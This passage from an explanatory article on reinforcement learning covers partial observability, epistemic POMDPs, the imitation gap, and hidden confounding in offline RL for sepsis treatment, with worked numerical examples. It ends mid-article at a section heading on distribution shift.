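The limit depends on the mirror-image assumption, which is reasonable when the agent has to reach a goal, because reversing every action reverses its progress. The assumption fails when the task is to stay still, because doing nothing works with either wiring. The limit also doesn't apply to history-based policies, which can try an action and see which way the machine moves.

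Benad and colleagues tested this in simulations of carts, robot arms and walking robots. They trained each method on 20 contexts and rescaled the scores so that most fell between 0 and 1. Domain randomisation, which here means training a single memoryless policy across all the contexts without giving it the current one, scored 0.71 on tasks where only quantities such as gravity or friction varied. A simple policy that was given the true context scored the same. On tasks where the context could reverse or swap the controls, or otherwise change which way the agent should act, domain randomisation scored 0.41 and the policy given the context scored 0.74. A recurrent policy that was not given the context scored 0.73 on both kinds of task.

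Hiding the context therefore barely lowered the score when one way of acting suited every context, but lowered it by nearly half when no single way did. The researchers sorted the tasks into these two groups partly by how well uninformed policies performed on them, so some gap between the groups is unsurprising. Comparing uninformed and informed policies on the same tasks gives better evidence of the effect of hiding the context.

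### Acting on the most likely state

A designer might instead estimate the hidden state and let the policy act as if the most likely state were the true one. The tiger problem, which the R software archive R-universe credits to Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), shows how this can go wrong. An agent faces two closed doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues use, opening the safe door gives a reward of 10 and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

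After one listen, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is. Opening the other door is then worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

on average. The agent has identified the most likely state correctly, but opening a door is still a bad bet. Opening is worth more than zero only when the agent is at least 100/110, or about 91%, sure. If a second listen agrees with the first, its certainty rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 97%, and opening is worth about +6.7.

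Whether to keep listening depends on the price. Suppose each listen costs 1, the tiger stays where it is, and the game ends when the agent opens a door. The agent could wait until the signals for one side outnumber those for the other by a fixed lead:

| Lead required | Chance of opening the safe door | Average number of listens | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
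| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | +4.2 |

Two or three consistent signals are worth gathering, but waiting for a lead of four gives up more reward than the extra certainty adds. This fits Kaelbling and colleagues' general rule that information is worth gathering when the improvement in expected value exceeds the reward given up to get it.

They also explain the rule geometrically. With two states, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the belief. The expected value of any fixed plan is a straight line over that range, and the best achievable value is the upper edge of these lines. This edge is convex, so uncertain beliefs in the middle are worth less than the average of the certain beliefs at the two ends. Listening tends to move the agent's belief towards one of the ends.

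Training a policy on the true state removes the reason to gather information, so the policy may never do so in use. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen. If a designer works out the best action for each possible state and lets the policy choose only among those actions, the policy will never listen either. Likewise, a government that could see every infection in the city would have no reason to test anyone.

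The shortcut is still tempting because the exact calculation grows quickly. A plan for the tiger problem specifies a first action and another for every possible sequence of signals that follows. With three actions and two signals, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most are useless because, at every belief, some other plan does at least as well. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an algorithm that avoids listing them all, but it can take exponential time on some problems.

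### Repeating the same mistake

The failures so far involve something the agent can't observe. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that an agent can face the same difficulty even if it observes the full state, because limited training data leaves it uncertain about the environment's rules.

One example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time, or it can read a map that shows where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

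#### The image-guessing experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its category until it is correct or has taken 20 steps. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the picture stays the same between guesses. The picture determines the category, so the task is a fully observed MDP.

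In one experiment, an agent learned from 10,000 pictures using DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. Its policy was deterministic and memoryless, in line with MDP theory. When it misclassified a new picture, it repeated the wrong guess at every remaining step.

The researchers compared the DQN policy with two other agents. One used the DQN policy for its first guess and then guessed at random. The other tried categories in order of likelihood according to a trained classifier, moving to the next after each error. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN policy did worst on new ones.

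The size of the difference depends on how often the first guess is right. If it is right for 90% of new pictures, the DQN policy makes an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 wrong guesses per picture, because it repeats a wrong guess instead of using the error to rule out that category. Guessing at random after the first error reduces the average to about 0.9. Ruling out each wrong category reduces it to 0.5, even if the classifier's ranking of the remaining nine categories is no better than chance.

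#### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by treating the rules themselves as a hidden variable. Let D be the training data and M an MDP that might describe the world. The data leave a probability distribution P(M | D) over the possible MDPs. In what they call the epistemic POMDP, each run begins by drawing an M from this distribution and keeping it fixed. The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. They prove that the expected return of a policy π in use is

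J(π) = E_{M ~ P(M | D)} [ J_M(π) ]

where J_M(π) is its return in M. The proof assumes that the true MDP comes from the prior distribution behind P(M | D), so a prior that omits the true rules gives no such guarantee.

The best policy for new situations is therefore the best policy for a POMDP, which generally needs memory. In the guessing task, that policy is the process of elimination. If the agent can't have memory, the best policy picks categories at random, each with probability proportional to the square root of its probability of being correct. With two categories at 80% and 20%, it should pick the first two thirds of the time and the second one third. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it matches the 80% and 20% probabilities and 0.2 if it can remember its first guess. If it always picked the likelier category and there were no step limit, it would guess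 wrong forever on 20% of pictures.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible MDP and still be worse than acting at random. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible MDPs and −200 per step in the other 1%, while doing nothing gives zero. Always taking the action averages 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step, while choosing at random between the two options averages −0.505. A policy with memory could take the action once and stop if the reward was −200.

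In another of their examples, the best memoryless policy takes an action that is not optimal in either possible world. One action earns 1 in the first world and loses 2 in the second, and another action does the reverse. If the worlds are equally likely, each action loses 0.5 on average, so the agent should do nothing and earn zero. Listening in the tiger problem is similar, because it is never the best action for an agent that knows the state.

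Adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution. For example, an agent might make ten left-or-right choices in a row and reach the goal only by going left every time or right every time, depending on the world. The best memoryless policy picks the first direction at random and then keeps going that way, so it succeeds half the time. If it has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of the nine later choices, its success rate falls to about 19%. A policy should be random where the agent is uncertain, and standard methods that encourage randomness throughout don't account for that uncertainty.

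#### An ensemble that hedges

Nobody can compute P(M | D) exactly for a complex task, so Ghosh and colleagues developed an approximation called LEEP. It draws several random samples from the training levels of a game and trains a separate policy on each. A combined policy takes the highest probability that any of these policies gives to each action, then rescales the results to sum to one. It can therefore still choose an action even if only one policy gives that action a high probability. During training, a penalty discourages each policy from straying too far from the combined policy.

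In tests on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, LEEP used four policies. Each method was trained on 200 levels and tested on the full range of levels. LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard training method, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. It matched PPO in BigFish, with less variation between training runs. The gap between training and test scores was smaller for LEEP in all four games.

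When PPO trained on only 50 Maze levels, its score on new levels fell below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO, but by a smaller margin, so having several policies accounts for only part of LEEP's benefit.

The experiments support the theory, but they are fairly small. They cover four games at the easy difficulty setting, with five training runs per result. The researchers chose these games because earlier work had found large gaps in them. LEEP also combines memoryless policies, so it can hedge between actions but can't work by elimination. Ghosh and colleagues call it a crude approximation because four policies represent only a few of the possible worlds.

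Benad and colleagues have since applied the idea to their reversed controls. In their account, when the wiring is unknown, a policy faces an epistemic POMDP even if it observes the machine's position perfectly. Small uncertainties about mass or friction do limited harm because the best action is similar across the possible values, whereas different wirings require opposite actions.

### Copying a teacher that saw more

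Developers often have more information during training than the policy will have in use. They can read the true state from a simulator, for instance, and use it to train a teacher policy. They can then use imitation learning to train a student to copy the teacher using only the student's observations. If the teacher's actions depend on information the student lacks, copying can fail even with unlimited demonstrations. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) calls this mismatch in what the two can observe the imitation gap.

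The best that the student can do by copying is to average the teacher's actions over the states that fit its observation:

π_student(a | o) = Σ_s P(s | o) π_teacher(a | s)

In the tiger problem, the teacher knows where the tiger is and opens the safe door at once. The student doesn't know where the tiger is, so it sees a teacher that opens each door half the time and never listens. If the student copies this behaviour, its average reward is −45. More demonstrations would only make its estimate of the 50–50 split more precise.

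*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a similar example. A student starts in the middle of a line and has to reach a goal at one end or the other, but it can see only a short distance. Its teacher knows which end has the goal. The student should pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. If it imitates the teacher, it instead moves left or right at random until it sees one of the ends.

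Suppose the ends are 10 steps away and the student can see one step ahead. The sensible strategy takes 19 steps on average. A student that moves at random until it sees an end, then remembers what it saw and walks straight to the goal, takes about 91. In the paper's experiments, students also learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own.

The gap can also make a student learn behaviour that has no purpose. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a robot that learns from a person who walks around an obstacle. If the robot can't detect the obstacle, it learns to make the detour even when nothing is in the way.

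*IGDrivSim* (2024), which introduces a benchmark for the problem in autonomous driving, isolates the effect in a maze. The expert always knows where the goal is, while the student sees it only when it is nearby. The researchers used PPO to approximate the best policy for the student's limited view. A student trained to copy the expert scored lower than that policy, so copying the expert hurt performance beyond the effect of the limited view itself.

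#### When does the teacher's extra information help?

*RAIL* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for the gap to be zero: given what the student sees, the teacher's observation must add no information about the teacher's action. For example, a teacher in the city could look at the exact number of infections as long as the student could work out the same action from confirmed cases and hospital admissions. The condition fails if two states look identical to the student but lead the teacher to act differently.

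Small errors can also accumulate. A wrong action may take the student into situations that the teacher never visited, where it has no demonstrations to copy and may be unable to recover. *RAIL* finds that this causes large gaps between teacher and student in leading imitation methods. It reports that its own method, which trains teachers to be compatible with their students, keeps the gap small.

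A teacher made compatible with its student must sometimes ignore information that the student lacks. In the tiger problem, the teacher would have to listen before opening a door, even though its input already shows which one is safe. This would lower the teacher's score, but the student would learn a strategy it could use.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* instead leaves the expert unchanged and adds a prior estimate of the cost of exploration. In the tiger problem, the demonstrations would show that opening the safe door is good, and the prior would give the approximate cost of listening. The agent can then weigh exploration against imitation, and it imitates the expert when there is no gap. Unlike many earlier remedies, this method does not need rewards from live interaction, but someone has to supply a reasonable estimate of the exploration cost, which may be difficult if no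 expert has ever had to explore.

Kompella and colleagues gave the true infection numbers only to the critic, so their policy never had to copy an action chosen by someone who knew those numbers. This is possible when a simulator can show what happens after each of the policy's own actions. Records of past human decisions don't show this, and anything the decision-maker saw but did not record may be a hidden confounder, affecting both the decision and its outcome.

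## Can a policy be learned from records that leave out what the decision-maker saw?

Hospital records show what doctors measured, what they did and whether the patient survived. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on records like these, without experimenting on patients. To do better than the doctors, the policy must do more than copy them, so the method has to estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. A hidden confounder can reverse that estimate, which makes confounding a bigger obstacle here than the imitation gap.

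In a made-up example, half the patients are severely ill, but the record omits severity. The doctors can see it, and they treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Survival is as follows:

| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60% | 40% |
| Mild | 95% | 90% |
| As the record shows them | 63.5% | 85% |
| If everyone had the same treatment | 77.5% | 65% |

Treatment helps both groups and raises average survival by 12.5 points. But 90% of the treated patients are severely ill, so survival among the treated is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 63.5%. Among the untreated it is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 85%. A policy trained on this record would never treat anyone. Its designers would expect 85% survival but get 65%, which is worse than the doctors' 74%. More records of the same kind would make the two survival estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

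Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, describe the same problem in sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. The sickest patients may receive fluids earlier and still die more often, so early fluids can look harmful. They add that adjusting for such differences is much harder when doctors make a sequence of decisions.

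### Evaluating a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. A common method, importance weighting, gives each recorded patient the weight

w = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

where the product runs over all the decisions in that patient's history. A patient counts for more if the doctors did what the new policy would have done, especially if they rarely did so in that state. Weighted importance sampling then takes the weighted average of the patients' returns.

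Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and the new policy treats all of them. If the record includes severity, each of the 450 severe patients whom doctors treated gets a weight of 1/0.9, and each of the 50 mild patients they treated gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Each group then stands for 500 patients, and the estimate is the correct 77.5%. If severity is missing, the record shows only that doctors treated half of all patients. Every treated patient then gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is 63.5%.

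The method therefore assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the past decisions and the outcome. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that the evaluation treats clinicians as if they chose treatments at random, at the frequencies observed in each state. Clinicians who have information the model lacks can get better results than a policy whose estimated value is higher than theirs.

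Importance weighting also requires doctors to have sometimes done what the new policy recommends. Over a long sequence of decisions, few patients will have been treated as the policy recommends every time. If doctors and the policy agree on each decision with 75% probability, independently, only about 22 of 3,855 patients would match on all 18 decisions. Gottesman and colleagues report that a cohort of 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of a few dozen for a real sepsis policy. They conclude that such data are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

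### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it to choose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

The researchers used 17,083 intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital, setting aside a fifth for validation. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states. The policy could choose from 25 combinations of doses, and the reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting, then solved the resulting MDP. They acknowledged that the data only partly represented a patient's condition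 and that a POMDP would also have been suitable.

The researchers built 500 versions of the policy, chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 stays at other hospitals. Its estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations, but this is weak evidence that the recommendations were better. Patients with complications may need unusual doses and also die more often, even if following the policy would not have helped them.

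When a deterministic policy is evaluated, a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the doctor departs from the recommended action. The researchers therefore evaluated a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. If those 24 actions share the 1% equally, and doctors chose the recommended action as often as the one they used instead, one disagreement still makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have.

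#### Criticisms and replies

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised both the states and the evaluation. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor restores it with a vasopressor within the same four hours, the summary for that period may show normal pressure alongside the drug. The policy could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The 750 states also omit recent trends, so a patient who is getting worse can look the same as one who is recovering.

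Jeter and colleagues were also suspicious of the original paper's result that, in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone had a higher estimated value than the doctors. In the survival example, never treating likewise appears to give 85% survival, while the doctors achieve 74%. Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation counts deaths in difficult cases against the doctors but, when scoring the AI policy, largely ignores those cases where it would have acted differently.

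A replication with 5,366 patients included one whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the replicated policy recommended no treatment.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this replication could not show how the AI Clinician behaves, because it used a different model and included only patients who had received both treatments. They also argued that one selected patient was poor evidence. They defended 90-day survival as the reward because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival.

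Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received neither drug, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not share this bias, since it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the policy simply learned to avoid treatment. But importance weighting is supposed to correct for differences in health between treated and untreated patients. If it failed here, either the states did not fully capture how ill patients were, or there were too few severely ill untreated patients to represent the severely ill patients who were treated. Both problems could also affect the AI Clinician's estimate.

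They also reported that simulating the doctors' policy in their model gave a predicted mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model fits the recorded decisions, but a confounded model can match the data just as closely. In the survival example, a model that used the misleading 63.5% and 85% would predict patients' overall survival under the doctors' policy exactly and still be wrong about the effect of treatment.

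In the same reply, they called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said it needed prospective testing. They had limited it to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, the estimated value of that action is based on a small share of the cases. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a later criticism that rare treatments can have high but noisy estimated values in severely ill patients, for whom the common treatments have consistently poor results. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate may therefore pick a dangerous treatment.

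Policies with better state representations still have to be evaluated on old decisions. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced AI Clinician II, which adds a recurrent network and a search over possible treatments. It scored higher than both the doctors and the original AI Clinician, but again by off-policy evaluation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) concluded that, for this reason, reliable benchmarks for such policies were still hard to establish.

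### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a policy, OVISS, that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then evaluated OVISS on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

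In the outside data, OVISS would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. OVISS would also have started the drug at a lower median dose of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling favoured OVISS overall, although the result was inconclusive in the small California group. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors acted as OVISS recommended (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

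Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how vulnerable this result was to hidden confounding. They reported an E-value of 1.46, which is the minimum strength, as a risk ratio, that a hidden variable would need in its associations with both the decision and death to explain away the result. The figure follows from a standard approximation for common outcomes. The square root of 0.81 gives a risk ratio of 0.9, whose inverse is about 1.11, and the E-value is then

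1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

By the same calculation, a strength of about 1.27 would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect. In the survival example, severe illness is nine times as common among treated as among untreated patients, and it raises the risk of death six- to eightfold. OVISS records much of a patient's severity, so whatever remains hidden is probably much weaker, but it could still reach 1.27, which is a low threshold.

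The record also omits plausible confounders, including the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that antibiotics and culture results are missing too. They also warn that the policy uses 14 current measurements without trends or treatment history, so it may treat different patients alike. The finding was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, different reward weights or a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99.

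Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. Murray and colleagues cite pooled evidence that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the risk of death by about 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. These trials did not test the timing that OVISS recommends, so they don't rule out a benefit from it, but they make a large effect less likely.

The 2025 study did not test OVISS prospectively, and its researchers said that bedside use would require randomised trials. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. A separate trial at the Cleveland Clinic, CASPER-Pilot, compares early with standard timing of vasopressin. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* gives a target of 300 patients, and DecenTrialz's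 *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* listed the trial as recruiting in March 2026. CASPER-Pilot bases the timing on norepinephrine doses rather than the OVISS policy, and mainly tests whether hospital software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at different times.

### Remedies and their assumptions

#### Limiting the hidden confounding

Analysts can calculate a range of possible effects instead of assuming that the record is complete. In the survival example, average survival if everyone were treated is

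½ × 63.5% + ½ × (survival of the untreated patients, had they been treated)

The last quantity is unknown. Without further assumptions, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. A sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming that hidden information changes a patient's odds of treatment by a factor of at most Λ. Any type of patient is then at most Λ times as common among the untreated as among the treated, and at least 1/Λ times as common. If s is the recorded survival of the treated patients, the unknown survival lies between

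max[s/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − s)] and min[Λs, 1 − (1 − s)/Λ]

The same formula gives the survival of the treated patients had they gone untreated. Together, the two calculations produce these ranges:

| Limit Λ | Survival if all treated | Survival if none treated | Effect of treatment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 63.5% | 85% | −21.5 |
| 2 | 47.6% to 72.6% | 77.5% to 88.8% | −41.1 to −4.9 |
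| 9 | 35.3% to 79.7% | 47.2% to 91.7% | −56.4 to +32.5 |
| No limit | 31.8% to 81.8% | 42.5% to 92.5% | −60.8 to +39.3 |

The true limit is 9, because the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1 and the odds for a severe patient are 9 to 1. The range for that limit includes the true effect of +12.5, but it is too wide to show whether treatment helps. An analyst who assumed a limit of 2 would wrongly conclude that treatment is harmful. The record doesn't show which limit is right, so analysts have to rely on medical knowledge or compare the limit with the influence of variables they did record.

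A cautious designer could replace the doctors' policy only if the new policy's worst case were better. With a limit of 9, the designer would keep the doctors' policy. Long sequences widen the ranges further, because even a factor of 1.2 at each of 18 decisions can compound to about 27.

#### Using proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one. Suppose nurses classify each patient as severe or mild and are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to treatment or survival. Comparing treated and untreated patients within each nurse category, then averaging the results, gives an effect of −15.8 points. This is only slightly better than the original −21.5, because each category still mixes severe and mild patients.

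If analysts know the nurses' error rate, they can undo the mixing. The nurses classify 74% of treated patients as severe. If p is the true share, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.74, so p = 0.9. Applying the same correction to the survivors gives survival rates of 60% for treated severe patients and 95% for treated mild ones. Repeating this for the untreated recovers the true effect of +12.5 points.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the analysts assumed the nurses were right 90% of the time, they would get −10.7 points. When the error rate is unknown, proxy methods generally use two proxies, one linked to the decision and one to the outcome. The first must not affect the outcome directly, and the treatment must not affect the second. Together they must carry enough information to distinguish the hidden states. For example, a two-way classification alone can't separate three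 levels of severity. Analysts can check some of these conditions against the data, but must justify most of them from knowledge of how the hospital works.

#### Randomising some decisions

If a coin flip decides who receives treatment, severe cases are equally common in both groups on average, whether or not anyone records severity. The trial would then show about 77.5% survival with treatment and 65% without. The designers know the probability of each decision, so the importance weights are correct too. Researchers could likewise use known testing probabilities to evaluate Greece's system for testing arriving travellers.

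Trials still need enough patients who resemble those the policy will treat, and they can test only the actions they include. Detecting a difference of 12.5 percentage points in mortality takes about 200 patients per group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If vasopressin reduced mortality from 40% to 38%, the 5% relative reduction found in the pooled trials, detecting the effect would take about 9,300 patients per group, so a trial with 300 patients is too small to detect it reliably. Evaluating a sequence of decisions is even harder, unless the trial assigns each patient to a complete policy from the start.

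### When medical practice changes after the records end

Correcting for hidden confounders gives, at best, the effect that treatment had when the hospital made the records. Suppose doctors now give antibiotics earlier. This raises survival among untreated patients to 70% if severe and 97% if mild. Among treated patients, survival rises to 68% if severe and stays at 95% if mild. The treatment now lowers average survival from 83.5% to 81.5%. The total error in the estimate from the old record has two parts:

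| Source of error | Calculation | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden severity | −21.5 − 12.5 | −34.0 |
| Change in practice | 12.5 − (−2.0) | +14.5 |
| Total | −21.5 − (−2.0) | −19.5 |

In this example the errors partly cancel. An analyst using the uncorrected record would recommend no treatment, which happens to be right under the new practice. An analyst who recovered the missing severity but ignored the change would recommend a treatment that now does harm. A large randomised trial from the earlier period would have measured the old effect accurately, but its estimate would be wrong under the new practice.

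Medical practice can change substantially over the period a dataset covers. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, note that one-year relative survival for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013 because of better treatment. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a learned policy may stop working well in the same hospital within a year if standards change.

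Changes within the recorded period are easier to handle than later ones. The OVISS datasets run from 2008 to 2023, and vasopressin became more common over time. If other care also improved, later patients would have been more likely both to receive vasopressin and to survive, which would make the date a confounder. Analysts can adjust for the date if the records include it. To estimate the effect of a change after the last record, they need new data or an assumption about how the change works.

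A learned model can also cause the change. Chen and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients, although clinical research shows that their risk is higher. The model had not accounted for the more intensive care these patients received. If a hospital had used the model's ratings to give them less care, it would have removed the reason they had survived.

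## What happens to a trained policy when the world changes?

Earlier antibiotics changed what the treatment achieved. A hospital could also admit sicker patients, measure blood pressure differently or start to value survival over one year instead of 90 days, and each change could spoil a policy in a different way. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such changes by splitting one step of the agent's interaction with the world into five factors:

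p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The symbols have the same meanings as in a POMDP, and r is the reward for the step. The state counts as a separate factor only at the start of a run, because the transition rule produces every later state. In the city, the five parts could change as follows:

| Part that changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The outbreak starts with fifty infected travellers instead of one |
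| Observation mechanism | Wider testing detects 50% of infections instead of 10% |
| Execution of the policy | Cheaper hardware rounds the policy's action scores, so a near-tie between two restrictions goes the other way |
| Transition dynamics | A new variant spreads faster in open shops |
| Reward | The government starts to count lost school days as a cost |

When a policy learns by updating its parameters, it acts differently, but nothing else has changed, so this is not a change in execution. If shopkeepers ignore a lockdown that the policy chose, their disobedience is part of the transition dynamics rather than execution, because the policy has still chosen the same action.

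The world can change between a policy's training and its use, or during use. If developers train the city's policy on a simulator of ordinary flu and the government uses it against COVID-19, the rules differ from those in training from the first day. If a new variant arrives in week 20, the policy may have worked well for 19 weeks, and a history-based policy still carries information about the old rules. Researchers usually study the first case as "out-of-distribution generalisation" and the second as non-stationarity. Wibowo and colleagues treat them as the same kinds of change at different times, and both can affect the same policy.

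An agent may not notice that the world has changed. In one example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera mirrors the image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so it can detect the change only through its own movements.

A policy that handles one kind of change may fail under another. RL-ViGen, a benchmark for policies that act on camera images, tests them in altered scenes without further training. On its tasks with a simulated robot hand, the methods PIE-G and SGQN both succeeded nearly 90% of the time in training. After large changes to the scene's colours, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. After large changes to the camera view, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

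### Why a local change can have global effects

The value of a state includes the discounted value of the state that follows. A change in one transition can therefore alter the value of the state where it happens and of the states that lead there, back to the start.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of 90 positions towards a door with a reward of 100 behind it. At any position it can instead stop and take a reward of 35. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking on is worth 99 from the position next to the door and about 40 from the far end, so the agent should always walk on. Then the lock starts to jam, and the door opens only 30% of the time. If it stays shut, the run ends with no reward. Walking on is now worth at most 29.7, which is less than 35, so the change to this one transition has switched the best action from walking on to stopping at all 90 positions.

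A frozen policy would keep walking, and from the far end it would earn about 12 on average instead of 35. A policy that keeps learning could take a long time to adjust. Basic Q-learning updates each position from the next one, so the effect of the jammed door moves back one position per walk and takes at least 90 walks to reach the far end, unless the agent replays stored experience.

#### The cost of updating the values

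Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied how much computation an algorithm needs to update the values when it is given the exact change to the MDP. The MDP has S states, A actions and runs of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Each change shifts probability from one next state to another for a single state-action pair. After every change, the algorithm must estimate the best achievable value from the starting state to within ε.

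In the worst case, handling each change takes about S × A × H operations, averaged over a long series of changes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. This is roughly the size of the whole table of action values. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, it is a billion operations. The bound holds even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best value reaches at least H/4 at some point or never exceeds H/100.

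The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about logic problems. The task in these problems is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, and SETH implies that no method does substantially better once each condition can involve enough variables.

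Papadimitriou and Peng use a known consequence of SETH, that given two collections of n sets each, B and C, it takes about n² steps to find out whether any set in C fits inside a set in B. They build an MDP of size about n whose actions represent the sets in B, then load the sets in C one at a time by changing a few transitions. The best achievable value is high only when the loaded set fits inside a set in B. Loading all of C takes only slightly more than n changes, so if each update took far fewer than n steps, the updates would solve the set problem faster than SETH allows.

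Many real problems may be easier than this worst case. The result also concerns values stored separately in a table. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that a similar limit applies when a neural network approximates the values, but they leave the question open. They suggest that restarting learning may be better than updating.

Adding an action is easier to handle than changing a transition. The average update time is about H⁵/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. A new action can only raise the values, because the agent can ignore it. The algorithm passes a rise back to earlier states only once it exceeds ε/4H. Since no value can exceed H, it can do this at most 4H²/ε times for each value. Changing transitions can raise and lower the same values repeatedly, so this limit doesn't apply.

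In the example with a billion table entries, H⁵/ε³ is 10 million for an error of 10 but 10 billion for an error of 1. The advantage therefore depends on having very many states or tolerating a rough answer. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that near-exact values still require a lot of computation even when the only changes are new actions. For the city, a newly approved vaccine adds an action and may leave the others unchanged, while a new variant changes the effects of existing actions.

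### Testing all five changes in one environment

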